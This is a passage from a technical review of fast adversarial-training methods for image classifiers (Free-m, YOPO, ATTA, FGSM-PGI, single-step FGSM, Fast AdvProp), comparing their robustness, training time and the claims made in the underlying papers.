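The time in the last row is based on Shafahi and colleagues' statement that a ResNet-152 takes about 2.4 times as long to train as a ResNet-50. They correctly point out that the larger network closes the gap, but it also reduces the saving from a factor of 3.5 to about 1.4, and whoever uses the network afterwards has to run 152 layers instead of 50. On this dataset, even two ascent steps against fixed weights gave more robustness than Free-4's replays.

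### Fewer sweeps through the data

With replay, the network sees each image on fewer separate occasions. Shafahi and colleagues themselves raised the concern that it may generalize less well to new images and may forget what it has learned. If all the informative images of one class fell into the first few minibatches, the network would train for most of a sweep without them. The minibatch also stays the same through all m replays, so when training includes random crops and flips, fewer sweeps mean fewer versions of each image.

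To separate the effect of replay from the effect of the attack, "Adversarial Training for Free!" trained ordinary networks with replay and no perturbations. Clean accuracy fell a little when m, the number of times each minibatch is replayed, was small, and drastically when it was large. Even at m = 16, however, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed above that of 7-step adversarial training.

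The ImageNet results are more concerning. Raising m from 4 to 8 lowered clean accuracy by 6.3 points and robust accuracy by 3.4. Because both fell, the usual trade-off between them cannot be the reason. Free-4 makes only about 23 sweeps through ImageNet, and doubling m halves that number. With a thousand classes to separate, losing those sweeps probably hurts the network more than the extra ascent steps help.

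Replay also affects the learning rate. Successive updates on the same images push the weights in similar directions, so eight of them act somewhat like one long step. This may be why Free-8 needed a smaller learning rate in experiments by Wong and colleagues. They raised each method's peak rate as high as they could without training diverging, and reached 0.2 for single-step and 7-step training but only 0.04 for Free-8.

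The best m depends on the dataset, and a trainer has to find it by trial. It was 8 on both CIFAR datasets, and 4 on ImageNet at every radius from 2/255 to 7/255. CIFAR-10 scores are fairly stable for m between 8 and 10 but fall by more than five points at m = 4. Each trial requires a full training run, though a Free-m run takes no more compute than ordinary training.

### Perturbations from old weights and other images

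All the steps of a PGD attack climb the same loss because the weights stay fixed, whereas each step in Free-m climbs a slightly different loss because the weights change between steps. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) raises a more basic objection to alternating single steps of this kind. Standard methods for min-max problems assume one δ that the algorithm can improve throughout training, but adversarial training has a separate inner maximization for every image, and progress on one image's perturbation doesn't help with another's. Replay partly addresses this objection, since the algorithm works on the same set of perturbations for m passes. But when an image returns in the next sweep, its attack starts from some other image's perturbation.

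Shafahi and colleagues describe the carried-over perturbation as a warm start. Wong and colleagues saw little reason to believe that a perturbation made for one minibatch would suit the next. They compared starting points in single-step training, where the choice matters most. On CIFAR-10, starting from zero gave 0.00% robust accuracy, starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation gave 42.37%, and starting from random noise gave 44.01%. The carried-over perturbation thus helped as a nonzero starting point, though slightly less than noise did.

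Teymourian and colleagues link Free-m to universal adversarial perturbations, single perturbations that fool a network on many images. If the leftover perturbation were partly universal, it would already be somewhat adversarial for the new images. Wong and colleagues' comparison with random noise provides no evidence that this helps training, but they did not run it on Free-m itself.

With full-radius steps, a perturbation value that starts at −ε but should be at +ε gets there in two steps, provided the gradient keeps its sign. Six of the eight updates in Free-8 then use the right value. None do in Free-2, because the trainer moves to the next minibatch before the network can train on the result of the second step. This may explain much of the rise in robust accuracy between m = 2 and m = 8, but m changes both the number of ascent steps and the number of sweeps through the data, so the causes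 can't be separated using the published runs.

*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) criticizes Free-m because each training image is still a single-step example and replay only reduces the problem. It reports that a Free-trained classifier kept FGSM examples in one group but scattered examples from BIM, a PGD attack without the random start, into several small groups, a sign that the multi-step attack had fooled it. Such a complete failure is hard to reconcile with the scores of Free-trained networks under PGD-20 and AutoAttack. The paper proposes carrying gradient information from one sweep to the next, so that each image builds on its own earlier attack rather than another image's.

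The criticism is stronger at larger radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radii from 1/255 to 16/255. Up to 6/255, all the methods they compared did about equally well. Above that, FGSM training suffered catastrophic overfitting, and so did Free-8 at a larger radius.

### Gradient reuse and batch normalization

The shared backward pass can also fail for a reason unrelated to the quality of the attack. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Fast AdvProp* when they tried to speed up AdvProp, a method that adds adversarial examples to ordinary training. AdvProp is meant to improve accuracy on clean and naturally degraded photographs, not resistance to an attacker. It keeps separate batch normalization layers for clean and adversarial images. With a 5-step attack, it needs seven times the compute of ordinary training because it makes one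 pass for the clean images, five for the attack and one for the adversarial images.

Fast AdvProp attacks only a fifth of each minibatch and uses a single ascent step. It adds random noise to those images and runs one pass, which gives both an input gradient for the attack and a weight gradient. A second pass, on the resulting adversarial images, gives another weight gradient. The method adds both weight gradients to the gradient from the clean images before updating the weights. Unlike Free-m, it computes all the gradients at the same weights and starts every attack from fresh noise, so it avoids stale and carried-over perturbations. Each epoch takes 1.2 times the compute of an ordinary epoch, so Mei and colleagues shortened training from 105 epochs to 87.

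At first the loss overflowed and training broke down. Batch normalization layers use minibatch statistics during training and running averages accumulated over training when the network is in use. Attacks usually run the network with the running averages. Mei and colleagues conjecture that the gradients conflicted because some were computed with minibatch statistics and others with running averages. When they switched the attack to minibatch statistics, training no longer broke down.

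The new setting caused another problem. Training accuracy on adversarial images rose to 88.0%, well above the 73.3% on clean images, although adversarial images should be harder. Minibatch statistics make the output for each image depend on the other images in its group. Because the attack and the weight update used the same group, the perturbations could leak the labels, as they do in FGSM training. Mei and colleagues trained on several GPUs, each of which normalized its own share of the images. To fix the problem, they shuffled the adversarial images between GPUs before the second pass, so that each image was normalized with a different group. The training curve returned to normal, and validation accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%.

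Two further corrections were necessary to beat ordinary training. One halves the weight of the noisy and adversarial images, since each attacked image contributes two gradients. The other rescales the gradients of the batch normalization layers, which otherwise learn more slowly than the rest of the network because each set of these layers processes only some of the images. With neither correction, accuracy on ImageNet was 76.20%, the same as for ordinary training, and with both it was 76.53%. The error score on artificially corrupted images fell from 58.5 to 56.4. The original 5-step AdvProp reached 77.0% and 52.0, so the faster version achieved less than half of each gain.

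Mei and colleagues also ran the equal-compute test that is missing from the Free-m tables. When they cut 5-step AdvProp to 15 epochs to match the compute of ordinary training, its accuracy fell to 66.8%. Training for fewer epochs with a multi-step attack is therefore not a general substitute for reusing gradients, although a learning-rate schedule designed for such a short run might have narrowed the gap.

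Free-m avoids the first fault because both gradients come from a single forward pass, which can use only one kind of normalization. The second fault could also occur in Free-m, since it attacks and trains on the same minibatch up to ten times in a row. Free-8's robust accuracy under PGD rules out a severe leak on CIFAR-10, but a mild one could still reduce accuracy.

### Free-m in current research

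Researchers still use Free-m when they need many robust networks and can accept losing a few points of accuracy. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained 36 network architectures on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, using Free-4 at a radius of 2/255. Multi-step training of the same networks would have taken several times as much compute.

Awad and colleagues tested how well an attack made on one network works on another. An attacker who cannot inspect the target can compute perturbations on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. The researchers chose eight substitutes and sixteen targets, half of each group trained with Free-4 and half trained ordinarily, and attacked 2,000 images. These are the targets' average accuracies; lower figures mean the attack transferred better.

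| Attack made on | Free-trained targets (%) | Ordinary targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free-trained networks | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary networks | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Attacks from robust networks transferred better to both kinds of target, and best to other robust networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on object shapes instead of fine texture. Different networks share those features, so a perturbation that disrupts them in one network also disrupts them in others.

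The attack used a radius of 16/255, eight times the training radius, so the 13.16% does not mean that robust networks fail against attacks of the size they trained for. Awad and colleagues describe the effect as a property of adversarial training in general, but all their robust networks were trained with Free-4. Perturbations from networks given multi-step training might transfer better or worse.

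Awad and colleagues' networks were also less robust than the original results suggest. Their ResNet-50 kept 31.5% accuracy under PGD-20 at a radius of 2/255, where Shafahi and colleagues had reported about 43% for the same architecture, radius and m. One likely reason is the step size, which Awad and colleagues set to 0.6 brightness levels instead of the full 2. With four replays, the network trains on perturbations that have moved at most three steps, or 1.8 levels, in response to the current images. If the previous minibatch left a value at −2 and it should now be at +2, it reaches only −0.2 before the images change. The carried-over perturbation is a minor flaw in Free-m with full-radius steps, but with short steps it can determine most of what the network trains on. Awad and colleagues also used the loss on clean images to decide when to stop training their convolutional networks, which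 may have favored clean accuracy over robustness.

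## The case for reusing earlier attack computations

Later steps could reuse both the perturbation from an ascent step and the gradient backpropagated from the upper layers to the first layer, but multi-step training discards them. Some methods hold the upper layers' gradient fixed for several ascent steps. Others store each image's perturbation and reuse it in the next pass through the data.

### Several ascent steps from one full pass

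Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, split the network after its first layer. Write z = f₀(x + δ) for the output of that layer and p for the gradient of the loss with respect to z. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

∇ₓL = J₀ᵀ · p

where J₀ lists how fast each value of z changes with each input value. Nearly all the computation goes into p, which takes a forward run through the whole network and a backward run through every layer above the first. Multiplying by J₀ᵀ involves the first layer alone.

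Their method, YOPO-m-n, repeats three operations m times on each minibatch:

1. Run a full pass at the current perturbation to get p.
2. Hold p fixed and take n ascent steps, recomputing only the first layer's part of the gradient.
3. Compute the weight gradient at the new perturbation.

The trainer then sums the m weight gradients and takes one descent step. Each round starts from the previous round's perturbation, so one full pass can provide both the next p and a weight gradient.

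| Training | Full passes per minibatch | First-layer steps | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Free-10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first-layer steps add little computation in a large network. A typical first layer takes 432 multiplications per pixel, so fifteen steps take 6,480, under 3% of what one middle layer of a wide network needs. Taken literally, the formulas require one more full pass than the m that Zhang and colleagues count, because the weight gradient is computed at the final perturbation. The published running times are consistent with m passes.

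### The argument from optimal control

Zhang and colleagues derive YOPO from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a process over time. They treat the network's layers as time steps and its activations as the state of the process. One player chooses the weights of every layer to keep the final loss low, and the other, the adversary, can change only the starting state, x + δ.

Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that the best choices must meet. It breaks one large problem into a small problem for each moment, linked by multipliers that measure how much a small change in the state at that moment would change the final result. In a neural network, these multipliers are, apart from their sign, the gradients that backpropagation computes, and p is one of them. The small problem for layer t involves only the product of its multiplier and its output, fₜ(xₜ, θₜ). Since δ appears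 directly only in f₀, an attacker who knows p can improve δ using the first layer alone.

The perturbation acts directly only on the first layer, but it still changes the activations of every later layer. p accounts for those changes only at the perturbation where the trainer computed p. The principle describes the solution, where p and δ match, and doesn't guarantee that p can stay fixed while δ is still changing. The theorem also assumes that layers are twice differentiable in their inputs, which rules out ReLU. The chain rule gives the same algorithm without control theory, so the case for freezing p depends on experiments.

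### When the frozen gradient goes wrong

Suppose the first layer has a single output z, and the loss rises by 0.1 per unit of z up to z = 10 and falls by 0.2 per unit beyond it. The attack starts at z = 5 with a loss of 1.5, and each ascent step moves z by 4 units. With p frozen at 0.1, three steps take z to 9, 13 and 17, and the loss goes to 1.9, 1.4 and 0.6, which leaves the attack weaker than at the start. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it would have reversed direction on the third step.

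The frozen p is therefore accurate only while the loss stays close to linear in z. It becomes less accurate as the attack moves further between full passes, which happens with larger n, longer steps or a larger radius.

In the standard designs of both networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer is a plain convolution. A convolution is linear, so J₀ is constant, and with p also frozen, all n steps point in the same direction and amount to one step n times as long. If the split comes right after that convolution, YOPO-5-3 with steps of 2 brightness levels is a five-step attack with steps of 6 levels, and YOPO-3-5 is a three-step attack with steps of 10, more than the whole radius. The inner loop then lengthens each step without correcting its direction, and a larger step size would have the same effect.

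YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 both take 15 ascent steps, but on an 18-layer network YOPO-3-5 reached 38.18% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 44.72% for YOPO-5-3. YOPO-3-5 also sums three weight gradients per update instead of five, so the stale p may not explain the whole difference.

### How much time YOPO saves

On a wide network, with the number of sweeps taken from the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10.

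| Training | Sweeps | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 105 | 90.07 | 39.18 | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 105 | 89.65 | 43.85 | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 105 | 87.30 | 47.04 | 2,713 |
| Free-8 | – | 86.29 | 47.00 | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 40 | 87.27 | 43.04 | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 40 | 86.70 | 47.98 | 476 |

Zhang and colleagues claim that YOPO needs a fifth to a quarter of PGD's GPU time, and in this table YOPO-5-3 needs about 18%. Much of that saving comes from running 40 sweeps instead of 105. Each sweep takes 11.9 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and 25.8 with PGD-10, so reusing p and making fewer full passes together cut the time per sweep by a little over half. The table has no PGD-10 run of 40 sweeps.

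The schedule may also have helped YOPO's accuracy, because robust accuracy tends to decline when training continues long after the first learning-rate cut. Zhang and colleagues' PGD runs continued for 26 sweeps after that cut, and their YOPO runs for 10. On the 18-layer network, YOPO-5-3 beat PGD-10 by 3.1 points under a PGD-20 attack, but PGD-10 scored only 41.61%, while a later multi-step baseline on a similar network reached about 52%.

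The experiment with TRADES is a cleaner test because every run had 105 sweeps. TRADES is a training loss that adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Training with a ten-step attack took 633 minutes and reached 44.50% robust accuracy, while YOPO-3-4 took 259 minutes and reached 46.13%. This version uses only the final perturbation for the weight update, because summing the gradients did not help. With the number of sweeps held equal, YOPO-3-4 still cut training time by more than half, at least on this network.

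On MNIST, with pixel changes limited to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, YOPO-5-10 reached 96.27% accuracy under a PGD-40 attack, compared with 96.56% for 40-step PGD training. YOPO reached that level within 250 seconds, while 40-step PGD training needed more than 1,250. Training with ten PGD steps gave only 77.00%, and training with five gave 42.39%. If those runs used the common step size of 0.01, ten steps could move a pixel by only 0.1, a third of the limit, so the low scores may be due more to the small total movement than to too few gradient computations.

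### The dispute with Free-m

Zhang and colleagues regard Free-m as essentially YOPO-m-1 with a different update rule. Free-m changes the weights after every ascent step, while YOPO changes them only after processing the minibatch m times. They prefer to wait because of momentum, the running average of past gradients that most trainers add to each update. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if momentum builds up over several perturbed copies of the same minibatch. Waiting also means that every ascent step on a minibatch uses the same weights, which removes one source of staleness in Free-m, but YOPO then makes only one weight update for every m that Free-m makes.

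In Zhang and colleagues' table, YOPO-5-3 is one point more accurate under attack than Free-8 and takes about 70% as long to train. Shafahi and colleagues replied that Zhang and colleagues had used a wider network and larger minibatches than the original Free-m experiments, and that both changes raise robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues trained the same wide network using Free-m with minibatches of 256 and m = 10, it reached 48.03% under PGD-20, against 47.98% for YOPO-5-3. The 0.05-point gap is well within the variation between runs, so the two methods are equally robust under this attack.

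The time advantage is also doubtful. YOPO-5-3 makes five full passes in each of 40 sweeps. Free-8 makes eight in each of 25, if Zhang and colleagues kept the published schedule. Both make 200 passes per image, so they should take about the same time. YOPO-5-3 took 476 minutes and Free-8 took 667, but the gap probably comes from differences in the code, since Zhang and colleagues ran the original Free-m implementation.

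### Keeping perturbations until the next sweep

YOPO discards its perturbations when it moves to the next minibatch, but ATTA-k, introduced by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, keeps them. It starts each attack from the same image's perturbation in the previous sweep and adds k ascent steps. Over ten sweeps, ATTA-1 can build a ten-step attack while taking only one step per sweep.

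Reusing perturbations works only if those made for the previous epoch's weights still harm the network after another epoch of training. Zheng and colleagues saved a network after each of three consecutive epochs, then attacked the network from the following epoch with perturbations made on the saved copies. They compared the number of errors and the loss on the two networks, and every ratio was above 0.93. Perturbations from networks trained separately with other random seeds transferred less well. They attribute the strong transfer between neighboring epochs to small changes in the weights, which barely move the boundaries between classes.

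The attacks also grew stronger over successive sweeps. On CIFAR-10, one step per sweep over ten sweeps produced as high a loss as a fresh 12-step attack. On MNIST, one step per sweep over 40 sweeps matched a fresh 35-step attack. With MNIST steps of 0.01, though, any attack needs 30 steps to move from the clean image to the edge of the radius, so part of this gain again comes from having enough steps to travel that far.

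Perturbations transfer less well early in training, when the weights change quickly, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA discards them every ten epochs and starts again from small random noise. Data augmentation also limits transfer. It usually pads each CIFAR-10 image with a 4-pixel border, crops a random 32×32 window and flips it half the time. This gives 81 window positions and 162 possible views, so an image rarely appears in the same view twice in a row, and a perturbation saved from one view would land on the wrong pixels of the next.

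Zheng and colleagues store the perturbed image with its border, at 40×40 pixels. After each attack, they undo the flip and the crop and write the new perturbation back to the pixels it belongs to. They take the next crop from this stored copy, so the image and perturbation stay aligned. Realignment raised ATTA-1's accuracy under PGD-20 from 42.55% to 50.96% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.65% to 85.71%. Misplaced perturbations seem to act like noise, which would explain the high clean accuracy and weak robustness without realignment. Turning off augmentation instead also left robustness weak, with 82.53% accuracy on clean images and 41.64% under PGD-20.

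These are their main CIFAR-10 results on a wide network.

| Training | Minutes | PGD-20 (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTA-1 | 134 | 50.96 | 85.71 |
| ATTA-3 | 267 | 52.56 | 85.44 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 335 | 48.24 | 86.43 |
| PGD-1 | 435 | 22.30 | 93.18 |
| Free-8 | 640 | 47.68 | 85.54 |
| ATTA-10 | 690 | 54.33 | 83.80 |
| PGD-10 | 2,027 | 47.07 | 87.49 |

ATTA-1 took a fifteenth of the time of PGD-10, but the stored perturbations do not account for the whole speedup. PGD-1 took more than three times as long as ATTA-1, although both need two passes per update. A factor of about three must therefore come from the schedule or the code. ATTA's schedule, like YOPO's, had only 40 sweeps.

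The comparison with YOPO-5-3 is fairer because the two schedules are nearly identical. ATTA-1 took 40% of the time, as expected from two passes instead of five, and was 2.7 points more robust. With the TRADES loss, the benefit was smaller. ATTA-1 reached 54.50% in 199 minutes, while ten fresh PGD steps reached 56.60% in 2,028 minutes. ATTA-3 came within a quarter of a point of the PGD result in 320 minutes. Zheng and colleagues report that the published code for YOPO-3-4 with TRADES did not converge in their experiments.

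*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* describes a similar method, SIM-Adv, which cut training time on CIFAR-10 by up to 76% compared with multi-step methods and lost less than 3.8 points of accuracy.

### What storage costs

Storing perturbations takes no extra passes, but the memory required grows with the dataset. For CIFAR-10, ATTA's padded copy holds 50,000 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 240 million values, or just under 1 GB at four bytes each. For ImageNet at the usual 224×224 pixels, the same copy would hold about 193 billion values and take around 770 GB, even without padding. That is far more than fits on a GPU, so the trainer has to keep the copy elsewhere and move part of it in and out for every minibatch.

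Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA-2 on ImageNet at a radius of 2/255, which took 97 hours on a single consumer GPU. Its accuracy under PGD-100 was 43.51%, compared with 43.40% for Free-4, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 60.70% compared with 64.44%. The training times are not directly comparable because the Free-4 run used four GPUs of a different model.

### Starting a single step from past perturbations

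In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned to stored perturbations to address a different problem, catastrophic overfitting. In their single-step runs, it began after 20 sweeps when the attack started from the clean image and after 74 when it started from random noise. It did not occur when they trained with two PGD steps. The second step of a two-step attack starts from an image that is already adversarial, so they looked for a way to get such a starting point without an extra pass.

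Their method, FGSM-PGI, has three versions. The first starts from the perturbations of the previous minibatch, as Free-m does, so they belong to other images. The second starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous sweep, as ATTA does. The third also keeps a running total g of past gradient signs for each image:

g ← μ · g + s, then start ← clip(start + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

Here s is the sign of the newest gradient, and μ sets how quickly old signs fade. The formula is meant to draw on all earlier sweeps at once.

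With the published value of μ = 0.3, the formula cannot do that. Each s is +1 or −1, so the past terms add up to at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, which is less than 0.43 and too small to outweigh the newest sign. The sign of g therefore always equals s, and the third version reduces to the second. Jia and colleagues nevertheless report a difference of about one point between the two, which must come from random variation or from code that differs from the printed formula.

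All versions can add a penalty on the squared difference between the network's outputs at the stored starting point and at the new perturbation. The penalty raises training time on CIFAR-10 from 51 to 73 minutes. These are the AutoAttack scores, in percent, for the best and last checkpoints of an 18-layer network.

| Starting point | No penalty: best | No penalty: last | With penalty: best | With penalty: last |
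|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.07 | 0.00 | 46.80 | 46.80 |
| Previous minibatch | 43.30 | 42.08 | 47.47 | 47.17 |
| Previous sweep | 43.39 | 42.84 | 47.94 | 46.83 |
| Running total | 43.99 | 43.26 | 49.00 | 49.00 |

Most of the gain over plain single-step training comes from the penalty. Without it, training collapsed when the attack started from random noise, but not when it started from a stored perturbation. Training no longer collapsed from either starting point once the penalty was added, and starting from the previous sweep's perturbation beat random noise by 1.1 points at the best checkpoint and by 0.03 at the last.

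The table also suggests that the perturbation need not come from the same image. Without the penalty, perturbations from other images did almost as well as the image's own, at 43.30% and 43.39%. In ATTA, however, just misplacing an image's own perturbation lost more than eight points. The step size probably explains the difference. ATTA-1 moves each value by about half the radius per sweep and depends on the old perturbation for the rest. FGSM-PGI moves it by the full radius, so a single step can overwrite most of the stored perturbation.

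Jia and colleagues also offer a proof that their starting points converge faster than random ones. It bounds the average length of the perturbation by ε/√d, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the bound is about 0.02ε. A perturbation with every value at ε or −ε has a length of about 55ε, so the bound cannot describe the perturbations used in training.

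On small networks, the best version of FGSM-PGI was more robust under AutoAttack than multi-step training and took less time to train. On CIFAR-10, it scored 49.00% after 73 minutes of training, compared with 48.68% after 265 minutes for multi-step training. The scores were 25.67% and 25.48% on CIFAR-100, and 17.56% and 16.00% on Tiny-ImageNet, with similar reductions in training time. FGSM-PGI's lead was larger under PGD-50, at 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100, so PGD scores alone would overstate its advantage.

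On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues used only perturbations from the previous minibatch, because the two image-specific versions needed too much storage. At a radius of 4/255, this method reached 34.93% accuracy under PGD-50 after 63.7 hours of training. Free-4 reached 33.08% in 127.7 hours, and a random start reached 32.66% in 44.5 hours. At 8/255, accuracy fell to zero with the random start but was 14.33% with the previous minibatch's perturbations.

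### Old gradients against new ones

*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, compared the starting points on equal terms by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each one and no penalty. With a suitable step size, random noise no longer caused a collapse, and the best random start reached 42.37% accuracy under AutoAttack. Stored perturbations reached 42.84% with ATTA and 43.26% with FGSM-PGI, in the same 51 minutes but with more memory. The comparison may undervalue ATTA as Zheng and colleagues designed it, because the paper's formula for ATTA includes neither realignment nor resets, and its ATTA scores are identical to the earlier scores for FGSM-PGI's previous-sweep version.

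A starting point produced by a small second network did much better, reaching 47.91% in 83 minutes. That network takes the current gradient at the clean image as input, which requires an additional pass. At this radius, up-to-date information about the loss helped considerably more than a stored perturbation.

On a wide network in the same comparison, FGSM-PGI with its penalty scored lower than multi-step training under AutoAttack, at 50.11% against 51.67%, although it led by 1.5 points under PGD-50. Training took 8.3 hours with FGSM-PGI and 31.9 hours with the multi-step method.

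Pan and Yao list three more recent single-step methods that start from universal perturbations. Storing a few universal perturbations instead of one per image would save memory, and FGSM-PGI's results with perturbations from other images suggest that it would reduce robustness only slightly.

Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, reuse old adversarial examples to improve accuracy rather than to save compute. In a small two-dimensional problem, they found that a network trained on one sweep's adversarial examples became vulnerable again to those from the previous sweep. So they keep the examples from the last K sweeps and add a loss term for each set, giving more weight to examples the network now gets wrong. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES alone on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The old examples don't have to be generated again, but the network still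 has to train on them, so each of the K stored sets adds about one pass per update on top of a full multi-step attack.

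## The case for a single attack step

Replaying minibatches and storing perturbations both start an attack from a point other than the clean image. Wong and colleagues suspected that Free-m worked more because of this starting point than because of the repeated ascent. If so, a trainer could draw the start at random, take one ascent step and skip the replays. They tested the idea with FGSM, an attack most researchers had stopped using for training because FGSM-trained networks had no robustness against PGD.

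### One step from a random start

For each minibatch, the trainer takes three steps:

1. Draw each value of δ uniformly at random between −ε and ε.
2. Run one pass at x + δ and take an ascent step: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε).
3. Run another pass at the new x + δ and take a descent step on the weights.

Unlike in Free-m, the trainer visits each minibatch only once per sweep and carries no perturbation over to the next.

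Robust accuracy depends heavily on the step size α. With α = ε and a radius of 8 brightness levels, a value that starts at −5 and should rise ends at +3, short of the edge at +8. Only half of the random starts let a value reach the edge. Wong and colleagues thought this attack might be too weak, so they lengthened the step to 1.25ε, or 10 levels. A value that should rise then reaches the edge from any start above −2, or 62.5% of the time. With α = 2ε, every value reaches the edge wherever it starts. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10 levels, but it was zero for steps longer than 11 levels because of catastrophic overfitting.

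Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017, in a method called R+FGSM. It moves each value by ε/2 up or down at random and then by another ε/2 along the sign of the gradient, so the total change to each value is −ε, 0 or ε. Wong and colleagues ran this training method ten times on MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.3. Its robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so its success depended heavily on the random seed. Drawing the noise uniformly from the whole allowed range raised the average to 72.92%, and also making the gradient step full-length raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The full-length step did not help without the uniform noise.

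MNIST also allowed a check for gradient masking. For small networks, mixed-integer linear programming can either find a harmful perturbation or prove that none exists. At a radius of 0.1, it proved 96.8% of test images safe for the single-step network and 96.7% for a network trained with 40 PGD steps. Both networks had trained at a radius of 0.3, but the exact search was too slow at that radius, so the proofs cover only perturbations up to a third of that size. Under a PGD attack at the full radius, accuracy was 88.77% for the single-step network and 89.90% for the 40-step network.

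### Results on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer network at a radius of 8/255 on one consumer GPU. They borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. The first is a learning rate that rises steadily from zero to a peak and falls back to zero, which lets training finish in tens of passes over the training data instead of hundreds. The second is half-precision arithmetic, which stores most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. They tested each network with 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts, and counted an image as robust only if all ten attempts failed.

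| Training | Sweeps | Passes per image | Clean (%) | PGD-50, 10 restarts (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 30 | 60 | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.37 |
| One step of 8/255 from the previous minibatch's perturbation | 30 | 60 | 86.02 | 42.37 | 12.21 |
| One step of 8/255 from random noise | 30 | 60 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.33 |
| One step of 10/255 from random noise | 30 | 60 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.17 |
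| One step of 16/255 from random noise | 30 | 60 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.06 |
| Free-8 | 12 | 96 | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.91 |
| 7-step | 40 | 320 | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.80 |

The comparison with Free-8 supports their hypothesis. Training with one step of 10/255 from random noise took 58% as long as Free-8 and reached almost the same robust accuracy, with clean accuracy 5.4 points higher. This gives no sign that replay adds robustness, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay because the two methods also used different learning rates and numbers of sweeps.

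Wong and colleagues also claim that single-step training is as effective as PGD training, but their table contradicts this. The claim relies on the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for a different network under a weaker attack, with 20 steps and no restarts. When Wong and colleagues ran 7-step training on their own network and schedule, it reached 50.69%, 4.6 points more than the best single-step run. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar gap when they repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Single-step training averaged 45.60%, even when stopped early to avoid a collapse, and 10-step training averaged 50.48%.

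Single-step training has the advantage when compute is limited. It reached 45% robust accuracy in 15 sweeps and 6.34 minutes, while 7-step training took 10 sweeps and 17.49 minutes. With a larger budget, 7-step training reached higher robust accuracy than any single-step run in the table.

### Where the speedup comes from

The introduction to "Fast is Better than Free" contrasts 6 minutes of training with 80 hours for the original PGD method. Most of that speedup comes from running fewer and faster epochs with the same number of ascent steps. On Wong and colleagues' hardware, the original code took 205 epochs of 1,456 seconds each, or 4,966 minutes. Their fast version of 7-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 10 epochs of 105 seconds each, which made it 284 times faster. Replacing the seven ascent steps with one made training a further 2.8 times faster.

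Free-8 benefited less from the same changes. Its training time fell from 674 minutes to 17.44, a factor of 39. It took as long as fast 7-step training because both made 80 passes per image, while single-step training made 30. One pass over the whole dataset took about 13 seconds in all three methods, so training time on this network was almost exactly proportional to the number of passes.

Half precision and a smaller network both shorten the time per sweep, but their separate effects can't be determined from the CIFAR-10 runs. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues timed both precisions on the same network, and half precision cut training time by 17% for single-step training and 26% for Free-4. If its effect on CIFAR-10 was similar, most of the fourteenfold speedup per sweep came from the smaller network.

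### ImageNet in twelve hours

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 15 epochs, using four RTX 2080 Ti consumer GPUs. They started with large batches of small images and moved to smaller batches of larger ones. Free-4 trained on the same machine for 23 epochs, using each batch four times in a row. Robust accuracy was measured against PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Radius | Training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Hours, single precision | Hours, mixed precision |
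|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | One step | 60.90 | 43.43 | 14.59 | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | Free-4 | 64.37 | 43.28 | 52.20 | 38.76 |
| 4/255 | One step | 55.45 | 30.18 | 14.59 | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | Free-4 | 60.42 | 31.08 | 52.20 | 38.76 |

The headline comparison of 12 hours with 50 is between a mixed-precision run and a single-precision one. At equal precision, single-step training was 3.2 to 3.6 times faster. Its robust accuracy was about the same as Free-4's at the smaller radius and 0.9 points lower at the larger one. Its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower, which the paper's abstract leaves out.

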